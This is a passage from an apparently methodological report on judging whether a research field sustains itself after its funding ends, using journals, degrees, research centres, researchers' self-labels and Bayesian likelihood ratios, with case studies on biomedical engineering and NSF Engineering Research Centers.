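A new journal is good evidence that a publisher expected a field to grow, but its continued existence is much weaker evidence that the field has survived. A journal can outlast the community that founded it, usually by widening its scope. Publishers often sell journals to libraries in large bundles, so a weak journal may lose little money, and its back issues still attract readers. When authors pay to publish, the publisher also has a reason to accept papers on other subjects.

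A field's decline appears in journal submissions earlier than in published papers. Suppose a journal receives 600 manuscripts a year during a programme and publishes 150 of them. Five years after the programme ends, it receives 300 and still publishes 150, so its acceptance rate has doubled from 25 to 50 percent. If 60 of those 150 papers are now on subjects outside the journal's original scope, its output in the field has fallen to 90.

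Few journals publish their submission figures every year, so the evaluator may have to ask the editors. Old versions of a journal's scope statement are easier to find, because web archives keep copies. If a journal drops the field's name from its title or merges with a broader journal, a larger discipline may have absorbed the field. The evaluator can check by following the journal's regular authors. If they now publish the same work in the larger discipline's journals, the old title no longer matters much.

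The number of new journals can also mislead. Nanotechnology journals grew in number during the programme, for instance, but publishers were launching titles in many other subjects at the same time. The evaluator should compare the number of new journals with the number in neighbouring subjects over the same years, and count only those that survive for about five years.

Conferences react faster because people decide each year whether to attend. But the funder may have paid for the venue and many participants' travel. If a meeting draws 400 people during a programme and the funder pays for 150 of them, the evaluator should compare later attendance with 250. If 260 people attend later, the unsubsidised audience has held steady, although the total has dropped by 35 percent. Some meetings also become a session at a larger society's annual conference, which is another form of absorption. The evaluator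 should treat 2020 and 2021 separately, since the pandemic cancelled meetings or moved them online in every field.

A small group can keep a field's journal and conference series going for a long time. Cold fusion still has both, although its co-authors never formed a large connected network.

### Degree programmes and posts

Degree programmes are stronger evidence because a university has to commit teachers and space to them, and because they train recruits for the field. Most governments publish the number of degrees awarded in each subject, using a standard set of codes. American colleges report theirs under the Classification of Instructional Programs, which gives biomedical engineering its own code.

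These codes are a poor measure of new fields. A new subject has no code at first, so its students are counted under a parent subject or "other". When it gets a code, its recorded numbers jump even if no university has opened a new course. Some data are available only for broader groups. For example, Data USA's statistics page *Biomedical Engineering* gives the average wage for all engineering graduates because it has no more specific figure. Universities also choose the code for each degree, so they can relabel existing degrees.

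New enrolments give an earlier signal than degrees do. A four-year programme that admits its last students in 2010 will still award degrees in 2014. Closures come later still, since universities often keep offering a course for years after students stop choosing it.

The evaluator has to separate posts that a university pays for itself from those that depend on grants. A programme may pay ten new professors for five years on condition that the university then takes over their salaries. Three years after the handover, the evaluator can count how many of the ten posts still exist. As with any permanent post, a better test is whether the university refills it when the first holder leaves.

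### Biomedical engineering after the Whitaker Foundation

Biomedical engineering is a useful case because its main private funder, the Whitaker Foundation, announced long in advance that it would close. The foundation began work in 1976. *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) reports that the foundation's governing committee decided in 1991 to close it in 2006, and raised spending to $70 million a year. The foundation concentrated on departments, which universities find harder to abolish than centres.

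It also made universities commit their own money. According to Boston University's *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering*, the foundation gave the university $14 million in 2001 and the university added $18 million. The grant helped pay for a building and for hiring 12 new faculty members, who held secondary appointments in eight other departments. A university that has spent more than the donor on a department has strong reasons to keep it open.

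The number of departments rose quickly while the foundation was spending. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, an admiring account from an association of donors, gives 22 in the early 1990s and 80 at an unspecified later date. The foundation put the number at close to 75 when it closed. These figures cover almost none of the period since 2006, so counts of accredited undergraduate programmes are more useful. ABET, the American engineering accreditor, had approved 20 by 1992, 33 by 2002 and 87 by 2012, according to the engineering society IEEE EMBS. Linsenmeier and Saterbak (2020), in *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education*, counted 118 and thought the number was nearing a plateau.

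| Year | Accredited programmes | Average added per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 20 | – |
| 2002 | 33 | 1.3 |
| 2012 | 87 | 5.4 |
| 2020 | 118 | 3.9 |

Accreditation dates lag behind opening dates, because ABET accredits a programme only after its first student graduates, at least four years after it opens. The fastest growth in accredited programmes seems to straddle the foundation's closure, but most of the 54 added in that decade must have opened while the foundation was still making grants. Even a programme accredited in 2012 opened in 2008 at the latest. The 31 added after 2012 are the better test of what happened without the foundation's funding. Most of them probably opened after 2006, though some may be older programmes that had not previously sought accreditation. *BME education after Whitaker*, a set of slides from shortly before the closure, noted that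 more programmes were seeking accreditation.

Universities also added about 67 tenured and tenure-track posts in biomedical engineering a year from 2001 until about 2014, according to data from the American Society for Engineering Education. The increase was nearly linear, with no obvious break when the foundation closed. ASEE Prism's *Growth Factor* reports that after 2002 the number of schools with programmes almost doubled while the number of students receiving degrees more than tripled, so the average programme grew.

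Judged by recruitment, training and posts, biomedical engineering is clearly self-sustaining. How far the Whitaker Foundation was responsible is much harder to say. Philanthropy Roundtable credits it with essentially inventing the discipline, which is too generous, because universities had taught biomedical engineering since the 1950s. The slides predicted that the field would keep prospering without the foundation and that the growth of programmes would slow, which is roughly what happened. They also listed advances in technology, better understanding of biology and student interest as causes of growth alongside the foundation.

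Student interest in health rose in subjects that the foundation did not support. The number of bachelor's degrees that American universities awarded in public health and related subjects rose more than sevenfold, from 1,430 in 2003 to over 10,900 in 2015, according to *An examination of the growing US undergraduate public health movement*. Public health is an imperfect comparison, because the Institute of Medicine called for more undergraduate teaching of it in 2003, but the increase suggests that biomedical engineering would have gained students without the foundation's support. *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* mentions another attraction of the field, which CNN Money called the best job in America in 2012.

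New funders also arrived before Whitaker left. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation funded research and teaching in the same field. More importantly, Congress created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) at the NIH at the end of 2000. Physics Today reported that the NIH proposed to start it with about $100 million, while groups representing radiologists and bioengineers lobbied for three or four times as much. By 2006 its budget was nearly $297 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*. That was more than four times Whitaker's annual spending, though much of the institute's remit was medical imaging.

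*BME 2.0* suggests that the foundation's enlargement of the field probably led to the new institute, NIBIB. If so, the foundation helped to create its own replacement, and NIBIB should not count as an independent cause in the comparison. But radiologists had their own reasons to want an institute, so some of NIBIB's money would probably have reached biomedical engineers without the foundation's help.

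Degree counts are also a poor measure of research funding, because tuition supports a department even when its professors win few grants. The foundation's closure probably harmed new researchers most. One grantee, Darrell Irvine, told Bloom that the NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund his work so early in his career. Another, Peter Ma, said that his grant had supported him until he won NIH funding. To find out how early-career researchers fared after 2006, an evaluator would have to compare the ages at which successive groups of biomedical engineers won their first large federal grants.

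### The Engineering Research Centers survey

A research centre is easier to create than a department, and often depends on a single large grant. Funders also tend to stop collecting data on centres when they stop paying for them. An award listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, funded a study of one group of university–industry centres partly because nobody had planned to collect data on them after they became self-sufficient.

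The best evidence comes from the Engineering Research Centers, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded since 1985. Each brings together several engineering disciplines, students and companies to work on a technology. The NSF usually provides between a third and a half of a centre's income. It pays for ten years (formerly eleven) and reduces its support in the last two. The centre then "graduates" and has to find its own money.

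Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of the 33 centres that had graduated from the foundation's funding by January 2010 and found that 27 (82 percent) were still operating. Of these, 23 kept all the primary features of an Engineering Research Center. These 23 still combined research, teaching and work with industry, studied whole engineered systems, and involved undergraduates and graduate students in research across disciplines.

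Most centres had nevertheless shrunk, as the next table shows. The first column of figures includes centres that had closed.

| Change since leaving the programme | All responding centres | Surviving centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Less money | More than 80% | More than 70% |
| Fewer faculty | 62% | 47% |
| Fewer undergraduates | 70% | 57% |
| Fewer graduate students | 57% | 40% |

Both statements can be true because one is about whether a centre exists and the other is about its size. Of the original 33 centres, 27 (82 percent) were still open. If 20 of those had less money than before, 26 of the original 33 (79 percent) would have lost income, counting the six that had closed. But the shrinkage is less widespread than the first column suggests, as fewer than half of the surviving centres reported losing faculty or graduate students.

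The mean income of the graduated centres also overstates what a typical centre had. The mean was around $6 million a year, but the median was about $2 million, because a few centres were very large. One centre had $50 million, ten times what it had before, and another had $0.3 million, a drop of 90 percent.

The survival rate also depends on how survival is defined. Williams and Lewis counted six centres as disbanded, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had merged into a successor that was still running. They counted 27 as active, including two that had only one or two faculty left. Counting the merged centre as a survivor raises the rate to 85 percent. Excluding the two small centres from the original 27 instead lowers it to 76 percent, and requiring all the primary features lowers it to 70 percent.

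Age matters more than any of these choices. The NSF first funded 14 of the centres between 1985 and 1988, and all 14 had left the programme by 2000. Only eight of them, or 57 percent, survived. All 19 of the later centres survived, but many had been on their own for only two or three years. The overall survival rate of 82 percent therefore includes many centres that had hardly been tested.

Williams and Lewis also suggest that the early closures happened because many of the first centres spent their final years applying for a second NSF award. Nine graduated centres applied and three succeeded. Later centres knew the odds were poor and planned for independence sooner. Both explanations are plausible, but six closures are too few to distinguish between them.

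### How far to trust the directors

The survey's obvious weakness is that the directors were reporting on themselves. All but one of the respondents were the current director, and most had led the centre through the loss of its NSF money. A director has little room to exaggerate whether a centre exists, because that is easy to verify, but has more room to exaggerate its influence. The reports of a long-term impact on the university (82 percent of centres) and a positive impact on the academic field (77 percent) therefore mostly reflect the directors' opinions of their own work.

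Directors of 26 centres replied, a good response rate, but the survey's breakdown by starting year implies that these included all six closed centres. That leaves replies from only 20 of the 27 surviving centres, so the finding that 23 centres kept all the primary features must rest partly on interviews, correspondence or other knowledge of the centres.

Some questions had even fewer answers. The percentages for faculty fit exactly if 15 surviving centres answered, 7 of them had lost faculty, and all six closed centres were counted as losses. One director's answer would then shift the survivors' figure by almost seven points, so a difference between 47 percent and, say, 55 percent would mean little.

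An earlier study by the research institute SRI International was less positive. It found in 2000 that most centres remained financially viable but that few seemed able to keep all or nearly all of the programme's features. The two studies covered different sets of centres and probably used different standards. Williams and Lewis did not count several of the most expensive parts of a centre, such as school outreach and test equipment, as primary features. Two-thirds of the surviving centres also said that the transition had harmed their teamwork, their focus on systems and collaboration between departments. A director can truthfully say that a centre still has a systems focus even if it does much less systems work.

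More recent counts suggest slow attrition. *Status of ERCs by Year*, published by the centres' own network, the ERC Association, lists 77 percent of 57 graduated centres, or about 44, as self-sustaining in June 2025, compared with 78 percent of 54 in August 2024. The number no longer operating as such centres had therefore risen from six in 2010 to about 13. Even if all the additional losses were among the 33 centres in the 2010 survey, about 20 of them, or 61 percent, would remain after at least fifteen years without the programme's money. The 2010 survey and the Association's count may define survival differently, and neither gives the size of the surviving centres.

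These rates also exclude centres that failed before graduating. The NSF reviews each centre in its third and sixth years and phases out weak ones, according to the ERC Association's *Overall Program Management System*. Eight of the 64 centres that operated between 1985 and 2014 lost their funding this way. If none of the eight survived in another form, adding them to the 2025 count lowers the rate from 77 to about 68 percent. A funder with gentler reviews would let more weak centres graduate, and would probably see more of them close afterwards.

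### Why a centre can outlive its field

A centre can use its director, laboratories, staff and reputation to raise money for work outside its original subject. Williams and Lewis found that 72 percent of surviving centres reported changes in their field of research or industry since leaving the programme. Over 80 percent had started new research programmes, and about half had changed at least one main line of work. Most directors said that changes in the field had made the transition easier.

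Industry funding often influences how centres change. The NSF had paid for long-term fundamental research, which companies value but seldom support, so a majority of centres took on more short-term, applied projects. One centre prospered even though the technology changed and consolidation in its industry cut the number of possible sponsors by 80 percent.

Changing mission is not a reliable way for a centre to survive. Of the ten centres that Williams and Lewis considered most successful, eight had planned to continue as they were, and most changed their mission little or not at all. Of the eight that struggled most, only three had planned to continue as they were. Centres may do best by building on what they already do well, or those in difficulty may have had no choice but to try something else.

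Universities may keep a centre for reasons unconnected with its field. Continuing centres typically received between $50,000 and $1 million a year from their university. Maryland's Systems Research Center became the Institute for Systems Research and won its own line in the state budget, according to a case study by the ERC Association. Its share of state money and its staff have since come under pressure, and it has to keep reminding the university of its value. The institute survives partly because professors from many departments want to belong to it, and they don't need to share a field.

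An evaluator can test for drift by applying the measure of topic retention to the whole centre. Suppose a centre had 20 professors working on its founding topic when its grant ended, and ten years later has 18 professors, three of whom still work on that topic. The centre has kept 90 percent of its size but lost 85 percent of its professors in the field. The evaluator should then find out where the other 17 original professors went. If most of them still work on the topic in ordinary departments, the field may be doing well even though the centre has mostly moved to other topics.

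According to the ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies*, the main lasting effect of NSF funding on education at most universities with graduated centres has been new degrees, minors and certificates, while undergraduate research and outreach usually declined. Georgia Tech's Packaging Research Center, which worked on microelectronics packaging, developed two courses and paid for them for about two years. It then asked the university to make them permanent in three engineering subjects, and the departments took a little over a year to agree. Because they agreed before the NSF's funding ended, the university has kept offering the courses every year without much support from the centre.

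## What researchers call themselves

Self-identification means the field names researchers use for themselves in CVs, profiles and surveys. Researchers largely choose these names themselves, whereas universities choose the names of centres and degrees. However, Kastenhofer and Molyneux-Hodgson note that some science policy initiatives explicitly target scientific communities and identities.

Self-identification matters because colleagues are unlikely to recognise a group whose members never use its name. Declining use of the name is also one sign that other fields are absorbing the group. Names are weak evidence on their own, though, because a chemist may need years to learn to work with nanoparticles but only a minute to add "nanotechnology" to a profile or delete it.

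### Where the names appear

A CV usually gives the fullest picture of how researchers describe themselves. Cañibano and Bozeman (2009), in *Curriculum vitae method in science policy and research evaluation*, reviewed nearly all the published studies that had used CVs to evaluate research. These studies mainly traced careers, followed people's moves between jobs, and mapped what a group of researchers can do collectively. Studying self-description was not a main use, so an evaluator who wants to do it has few models to copy.

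Gaughan (2009), in *Using the curriculum vitae for policy research*, used CVs to study the careers of clinical scientists whom the NIH had supported through research centres and training. Gaughan calls the CV "prospective, unobtrusive, complete, and available". Its unobtrusiveness is valuable here because researchers write CVs for other purposes, so the evaluator's question cannot influence them. But CVs are not a complete record of how researchers describe themselves, since people adapt a CV to its reader. A CV attached to a nanotechnology grant application will probably emphasise nanotechnology more than the same person's departmental page does.

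CV formats also change. *Although hard to define narrative CVs are changing how we think* (2023), a London School of Economics blog post, notes that various organisations now recommend narrative CVs, in which researchers describe their contributions in prose. Prose has more room for field names than a list of posts and papers. If a researcher has switched from a list to a narrative, the evaluator should compare only a part that both CVs contain, such as the opening line.

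Web archives keep old copies of many laboratory pages, but laboratories often leave their pages unedited for years. Job titles change even more slowly because the university has to agree. A title is therefore stronger evidence than a profile when it is new but weaker later, since a professor of nanoscience may keep it until retirement.

ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier, lets people add keywords to their records. It releases its public data every year, so comparisons over time are easy, although many records have no keywords. Google Scholar profiles show only current areas of interest. They list at most five, so a researcher may delete a field's name just to make room for a new interest.

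### Finding members from Google Scholar labels

Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar (2018), in *A novel method for depicting academic disciplines through Google Scholar Citations*, tested whether they could use Google Scholar profiles to identify the members of their own field, bibliometrics, which measures publications and their use. They extracted 619 terms that appeared at least five times in the titles or keywords of 7,143 articles from four specialist journals, one of them online, and a conference series. They then looked for profiles that listed these terms as interests.

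The words in papers were a poor guide to the labels researchers chose for themselves. "Citation index" appeared in the titles of 89 articles, but nobody listed it as an interest. "H-index" appeared in 152 titles and one profile. "Science and technology policy" appeared in no titles, yet 72 people used it, and the team found it only through extra searches for authors and institutions. An evaluator who takes labels only from a field's papers will therefore miss some of its members.

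The final list had 18 labels. The team also searched for misspellings and translations, and rejected labels that other fields share, such as "information science", which 61 profiles used.

*2024 Google Scholar Research Interest Ranking for Top 3260 Computer Science Authors* (2025) instead assigns each free-text interest to a category in an existing classification of computer science topics. This is practical for thousands of people, but the classification, like the codes for degrees, may not yet include a new field.

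Researchers who use a field's label may not work in it. Martín-Martín and colleagues read the profiles and removed people whose publications had nothing to do with bibliometrics. They called the others specialists if at least half of the papers that counted towards their h-index were in the field. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) A companion article, *Author-level metrics in the new academic profile platforms* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and Delgado López-Cózar, 2018), reports that 396 of the 811 people who remained were specialists. The other 415 published in the field only occasionally or worked in a neighbouring one. Not all of the 811 had used the label, since the team found some of them through their papers.

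Their test for specialists would not work well in a study of survival. An h-index is based on a researcher's most cited papers, many of which are old. Someone who left the field eight years ago could still pass, while someone who joined two years ago could fail. An evaluator should apply the same threshold to papers from the last three to five years.

### Following people instead of pages

The evaluator should start from a list of people, because a search for the field's name misses everyone who has stopped using it. The list should include the programme's grantees, their students, a comparison group, and researchers who entered the field after the funding ended.

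The number of pages can also grow because more researchers join Google Scholar, even if the field isn't growing. Martín-Martín and colleagues cite two studies of the same 57 presenters at a 2010 bibliometrics conference. In the first, 23 percent had public Google Scholar profiles, and in the second, 53 percent did. If all of them had listed "bibliometrics", the number of pages with that label would have risen from 13 to 30 without anyone changing their mind about their field. Google Scholar also overrepresents younger researchers and those in computing and engineering.

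For each person, the evaluator then looks for archived copies of the same kind of document from before the programme began, from its last year, and from about three and eight years after it ended. An archive records when it saved a page, not when the researcher last edited it, so the evaluator should check the date of the latest paper or news item on the page. The evaluator should treat a missing copy as missing data, not as a dropped label, and report how many copies are missing in each group, because people who leave research often lose their pages.

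Next, someone other than the two coders removes names, lists of grants and funders' logos from the copies so that the coders don't know who had funding. The coders then work from an agreed list of variants of the field's name and record whether the name comes first, appears among others or is absent. They should also report how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each coder finds the name on 20 percent of pages, they would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90 percent, they gain 22 of the 32 points possible above chance, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.69.

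Finally, the evaluator follows each person from one date to the next. Suppose that 80 of 300 researchers use a field's name in the last year of its programme and 60 use it five years later. The total has fallen by a quarter, but perhaps only 35 of the original 80 kept the name, while 45 dropped it and 25 others adopted it. The 25 are the most encouraging sign, because they took up the name after the programme had stopped rewarding its use.

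The 45 researchers who dropped the field's name make up 56 percent of its original users. This may be less serious than it sounds, because researchers revise their descriptions of themselves throughout their careers. If 30 percent of similar researchers dropped the name of an established speciality over the same years, only the other 26 percentage points need explaining.

### Who claims the name while there is money

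The labels researchers use while funding lasts are the hardest to interpret. In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. The two core communities, futurists and government officials, at first broadened their definition of nanotechnology and whom they counted as members to attract money and cultural support.

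The growing resources then attracted three peripheral communities (service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists), which began to claim membership. Some of them stretched the definition further. The core communities now saw a threat to their identity and their access to resources, so they switched to arguing for a narrower definition and used it to police other people's claims to membership. The peripheral communities that identified only weakly with the field pursued their own interests, whether or not the definition still matched the membership.

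Grodal places scientists on the periphery of the field, so the people whose labels an evaluator would count were among those who claimed membership as the money grew. The number of people using the label at a programme's height is a poor baseline because some of them were there only for the funding. The evaluator should report separately on those who used the label before it attracted money.

Fewer researchers may also use the field's label while the funding continues, if the core groups narrow the definition and some researchers no longer qualify or no longer dare to use it. Their work may not have changed. Recording how the funder and the main societies defined the field at each date helps distinguish a change in the definition from researchers leaving the field.

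Grodal's study ends in 2005, when American nanotechnology funding was still running, so it provides no direct evidence about what happens after funding ends. Its argument implies that the people least attached to the name would drop it first once it no longer benefited them. That is plausible, but it is an inference from one field.

In *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley compared labels with actual work, though in companies rather than universities. Between 2004 and 2006 they interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms that had some association with nanotechnology. They also examined the firms' products and technical capabilities, and found that only 31 of the firms worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. In an earlier count, Woolley found such capabilities in an even smaller share of firms, 298 of the 1,682 listed in five nanotechnology directories.

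Just over a third of the executives claimed the label, a quarter rejected it, and almost 40 percent hedged. One who hedged used her company's full name, which included "nano", with some audiences and only its initials with others. Another executive's firm, which had made the same kind of products for 50 years, relabelled itself a nanotechnology company after the term appeared.

Among executives whose firms had the capabilities, 46 percent claimed the label, compared with 25 percent of the others. Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between label and capability, but with only 59 people, their test could easily have missed a real difference of this size. It is safer to conclude that the label was a very unreliable guide to a firm's work. Researchers have different incentives from executives, but they also write for several audiences, and some probably hedge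 in the same way.

Feelings about a field also affect whether researchers use its label. Grodal and Granqvist (2014) found in *Great Expectations* that people's emotional responses to the public discussion of nanotechnology played an important role in their decisions to take part. If enthusiasm and funding decline at about the same time, either may cause the label to disappear, and comparison with an unfashionable field won't separate the two effects.

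### Asking researchers directly

Surveys can reveal things that profiles don't, such as why someone stopped using a field's name, but they depend on people replying. In their study of the Sloan Foundation's programme on microbes in buildings, Hicks and colleagues emailed 80 funded researchers to ask what percentage of their work they would class as microbiology, building science or "other", and 30 replied.

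The team planned to use these answers to classify all the researchers in the study by discipline. They looked for links between the answers and three features of each person's publications: the subject areas of the journals, all the words in the abstracts, and the 1,000 most informative of those words. They found no association they could use for the classification and, with limited resources, gave up. The study therefore has no measure of whether its collaborations were between microbiologists and building scientists.

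The failure does not show that self-description is unrelated to publications. Thirty people are far too few to work out which of 1,000 words go with which discipline, and a journal's subject area may be a poor description of an individual author. The question would also have been a poor test of whether a new field had formed, because it offered only the two parent disciplines and "other", so researchers who identified with the new field had no way to say so.

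A low response rate leaves a wide range of possible answers. Suppose 80 researchers are surveyed, 30 reply, and 18 of those, or 60 percent, say they belong to the new field. The true share could be anywhere from 23 percent, if none of the other 50 belong, to 85 percent, if all of them do. People who reply probably also feel more attached to the field than those who don't. The evaluator can narrow the range by coding the public profiles of those who didn't reply. It also helps to run the first survey while the programme is still funding grantees, when they have more reason to answer, and to ask the same people the same questions years later.

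### Dropping the name and dropping the work

Labels are much more informative when combined with topic retention. The evaluator has to identify work on the topic by its technical terms or by reading it, not by the field's name, or the two measures will partly count the same thing. The table takes two invented fields, each with 100 researchers who used the field's name in the last year of its programme, and classifies those researchers eight years later.

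| Field's name | Work on the topic | Field A | Field B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Continues | 30 | 35 | Still a member of the field |
| Kept | Stopped | 10 | 5 | Old page, job title or reputation |
| Dropped | Continues | 35 | 5 | Absorption, or earlier relabelling |
| Dropped | Stopped | 25 | 55 | Has left the topic |

In both fields, 60 of the 100 researchers have stopped using the field's name, so a study of labels alone would show no difference. But 65 still work on the topic in Field A and only 40 in Field B.

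Suppose that, of the 35 people in Field A who dropped the name and continued the work, 20 had done the same work under another name before the programme. They had only relabelled it, so they are not losses. The other 15 took up the topic during the programme and have continued it inside another field, which is good evidence of absorption.

Field B has lost more of its work than Field A, but it has slightly more people who both do the work and use the field's name. A student searching for a supervisor by the field's name would find 35 in Field B and 30 in Field A, where many people with the right skills now describe themselves as something else.

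## Reading the indicators together

Labels alone could not distinguish Field A from Field B, but labels combined with topic retention could. An evaluator can use all eight indicators to try to distinguish the four outcomes: survival on varied support, absorption, a new patron, and a remnant.

### What each outcome predicts

The table shows roughly what to expect five to ten years after the funding ends. A dagger (†) marks a cell that has the same expected result as at least one other outcome, so the indicator does not distinguish between them.

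| Indicator | Varied support | Absorption | New patron | Remnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic retention, judged by technical terms | Close to comparison group † | Close to comparison group † | Close to comparison group † | Well below comparison group |
| Tie persistence within the field, counting dropouts | Close to comparison group † | Well below comparison group † | Close to comparison group † | Well below comparison group † |
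| Share of references to the field's own papers | Steady † | Falls † | Steady † | Falls † |
| Journals | Submissions steady † | Submissions fall † | Submissions steady † | Submissions fall † |
| Degrees and posts | Universities refill posts from their own budgets | Host disciplines take over the teaching and posts | Patron pays for many of the new posts | Posts lapse when their holders leave |
| Centres | Most keep their topic † | Most close or change topic † | Most keep their topic † | Most close or change topic † |
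| Labels | Most people keep the name † | Most people drop the name † | Most people keep the name † | Most people drop the name † |
| Effective number of funders, with total spending | Several funders, steady spending † | Several funders, steady spending † | Close to one funder, steady spending | Any number of funders, very little spending |

Ties, citations, journals, centres and labels all show whether the field is still a separate group, but they cannot distinguish absorption from collapse, or varied support from a new patron. Topic retention singles out a remnant, and funding data single out a new patron. In principle, retention, funding and any one of the first five indicators are therefore enough to identify all four outcomes. Degrees and posts could do so alone, but they take longest to change.

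These tendencies have exceptions. Low retention, for example, does not mean a field is a remnant if newcomers have replaced the people who left. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's support for teaching non-profit management is another exception. The foundation spent $13.5 million between 1997 and 2002, mostly on university centres and programmes. *Assessing Philanthropic Impact* (Weber and Long, 2021) looked at the 19 American grantees almost two decades later. Three seemed to have dropped or cut back their programmes, and five had closed the funded unit or changed its focus.

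The field still grew. Indiana University turned its centre into a school of philanthropy, and "nonprofit management education" gave way to the broader "nonprofit and philanthropic studies". An evaluator who tracked only the funded centres and the old name would have concluded that the field was in trouble. Weber and Long's interviews are weaker evidence than their list of closures, because the interviews covered members of only 11 of the 19 teams and Long had written the foundation's progress reports on the programme.

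### When each indicator can be read

The evaluator should count the years from when grantees run out of money, not from the funder's last award. The timings below are estimates.

| Years after the money runs out | What the evaluator can read |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | New grants from other funders, laboratory payrolls, doctoral intake |
| 1–3 | Journal submissions, conference attendance without subsidies |
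| 3–5 | Paper counts, labels, citations to recent papers, a first reading of topic retention |
| 5–8 | A second reading of topic retention, tie persistence, citation communities, degrees awarded |
| 8 or more | Refilled posts, the survival and topics of centres, journal closures |

Tie persistence is measured late because the evaluator has to wait until the remaining papers from the grants are published and then collect about three years of new ones.

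*The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) gives some support to the estimate for papers. It compared researchers who had Swiss National Science Foundation grants with matched researchers who did not. The grants added about one article in each of the three years after the funding year. After four years, follow-up grants could confound the result.

The study followed researchers from the start of their grants. The delay before publications change may be different when funding ends, since nobody has to hire staff or set up equipment before papers stop, although papers already under way will still appear. The study also found that the effect on citations weakened somewhat over time, which suggests that researchers publish their most important results first. A programme's last papers may therefore attract fewer citations even if the field is healthy.

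Some of the earliest evidence may already be in a funder's files. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lisa Quay, who ran the Student Experience Research Network, an American education research group. Her team had been collecting information on who gave and received funding in the field, but had not thought of it as an early indicator.

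Evidence for the later rows is scarce. Buehler, Daley and Demes (2024) note in *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* that few studies of collaborative programmes look beyond a few years. Their own study covers a Canadian programme on gravity from 1986 and compares its members with matched authors, but it examines the effects of long support, not what happens when support ends.

### How far a result should move a judgement

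A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of a result if the field is self-sustaining, divided by the probability of that result if the field is not. Multiplying the odds that the field is self-sustaining by this ratio gives the updated odds after the result.

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a field is self-sustaining, then learns that its doctoral intake has held up without the original funder. If that happens in 80 percent of self-sustaining fields and 20 percent of others, the ratio of those rates is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Suppose the evaluator instead learns only that the field's main journal is still publishing. If that is true of 90 percent of self-sustaining fields and 75 percent of others, the ratio is 1.2, and the probability rises only to 55 percent.

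The journal's closure would be more informative. It happens in 10 percent of self-sustaining fields and 25 percent of others, a ratio of 0.4, so it lowers the probability that the field is self-sustaining from 50 to 29 percent. Evaluators call this kind of evidence a hoop test. A true theory should nearly always pass it, so failing counts heavily against the theory. A "smoking gun" is often missing even when the theory is true but is convincing when found. A university refilling a named chair from its own budget is a good candidate. If 40 percent of self-sustaining fields have such a case and only 5 percent of others do, finding one raises the probability from 50 to 89 percent, and finding none lowers it only to 39 percent.

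The probability of survival also depends on the starting odds. If the evaluator thought beforehand that one such field in five survives, a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 50 percent, compared with 80 percent from even odds.

These percentages are invented, and real ones would also be matters of judgement, because nobody has a large collection of formerly funded fields with known outcomes. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) suggests using ranges when evaluators can't defend exact figures. If a steady doctoral intake occurs in 70 to 90 percent of self-sustaining fields and 15 to 30 percent of others, seeing one raises the probability that a field is self-sustaining from 50 percent to between 70 and 86 percent. An evaluator can be fairly comfortable with a verdict that holds at both ends of the range.

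The same method works with all four outcomes. Suppose each starts with a probability of 25 percent, and a survey then finds that most researchers have dropped the field's name. If the chance of that finding is 80 percent under absorption, 70 percent under a remnant, and 20 percent under each of the other two, absorption rises to 42 percent and a remnant to 37 percent. Now suppose topic retention is also close to the comparison group's, and the chance of this is 20 percent under a remnant and 70 percent under each of the other three outcomes. Absorption rises to 57 percent, and the other three end at 14 percent each.

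### Why linked results cannot simply be multiplied

The last step multiplied the evidence from labels by the evidence from retention. This is correct only if the two are independent given the outcome, meaning that among fields with the same outcome, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other.

Befani calculates that six independent results, each only 1.5 times likelier if a theory is true, raise its probability from 50 to 92 percent. Treating linked results as independent overstates the probability. Suppose high values for tie persistence, citations, journal submissions and labels are each twice as likely if the field has survived. If the four are independent, their ratios multiply to 16, which raises the probability of survival from 50 to 94 percent. If all four are high because one large laboratory is still active, publishing with the same partners and citing its own work, they amount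 to little more than one result, and the probability should be nearer 67 percent. An error in the publication database could also push several indicators in the same direction.

Results can also be independent of one another under one hypothesis but linked under the other. In Befani's example, an organisation's staff have more reason to agree on a positive account if its work has failed. Researchers in a struggling field may similarly work together to keep up its journal, conference and name, while those in a thriving field have less need to.

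One of Befani's remedies is to estimate how much each result adds once the earlier ones are known. If topic retention has a ratio of 2, and tie persistence has a ratio of only 1.3 when retention is already high, the combined ratio is 2.6, or 72 percent. But Befani has found this mostly impractical, partly because the estimates are hard to keep consistent when the order of the evidence changes. Another remedy, which Befani was still developing in 2020, is to discount each linked result.

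The simplest remedy is to treat linked results as a single piece of evidence with one ratio. An evaluator might use one ratio for publications and labels, another for funding, and a third for recruitment and posts. Even these three are linked, because grants pay for students, so multiplying the ratios probably still overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Setting thresholds before looking

An evaluator who already knows that a field has kept 62 percent of its authors can decide whether it counts as surviving by setting the threshold at 60 or 65 percent. *Bayesian confidence updating*, by the evaluation consultancy Itad, recommends assigning the probabilities behind each likelihood ratio before collecting any evidence, to limit confirmation bias. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group similarly asks evaluators to state the traces they expect to find and then test for them.

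A plan for a field whose money ran out in 2020 might specify the following:

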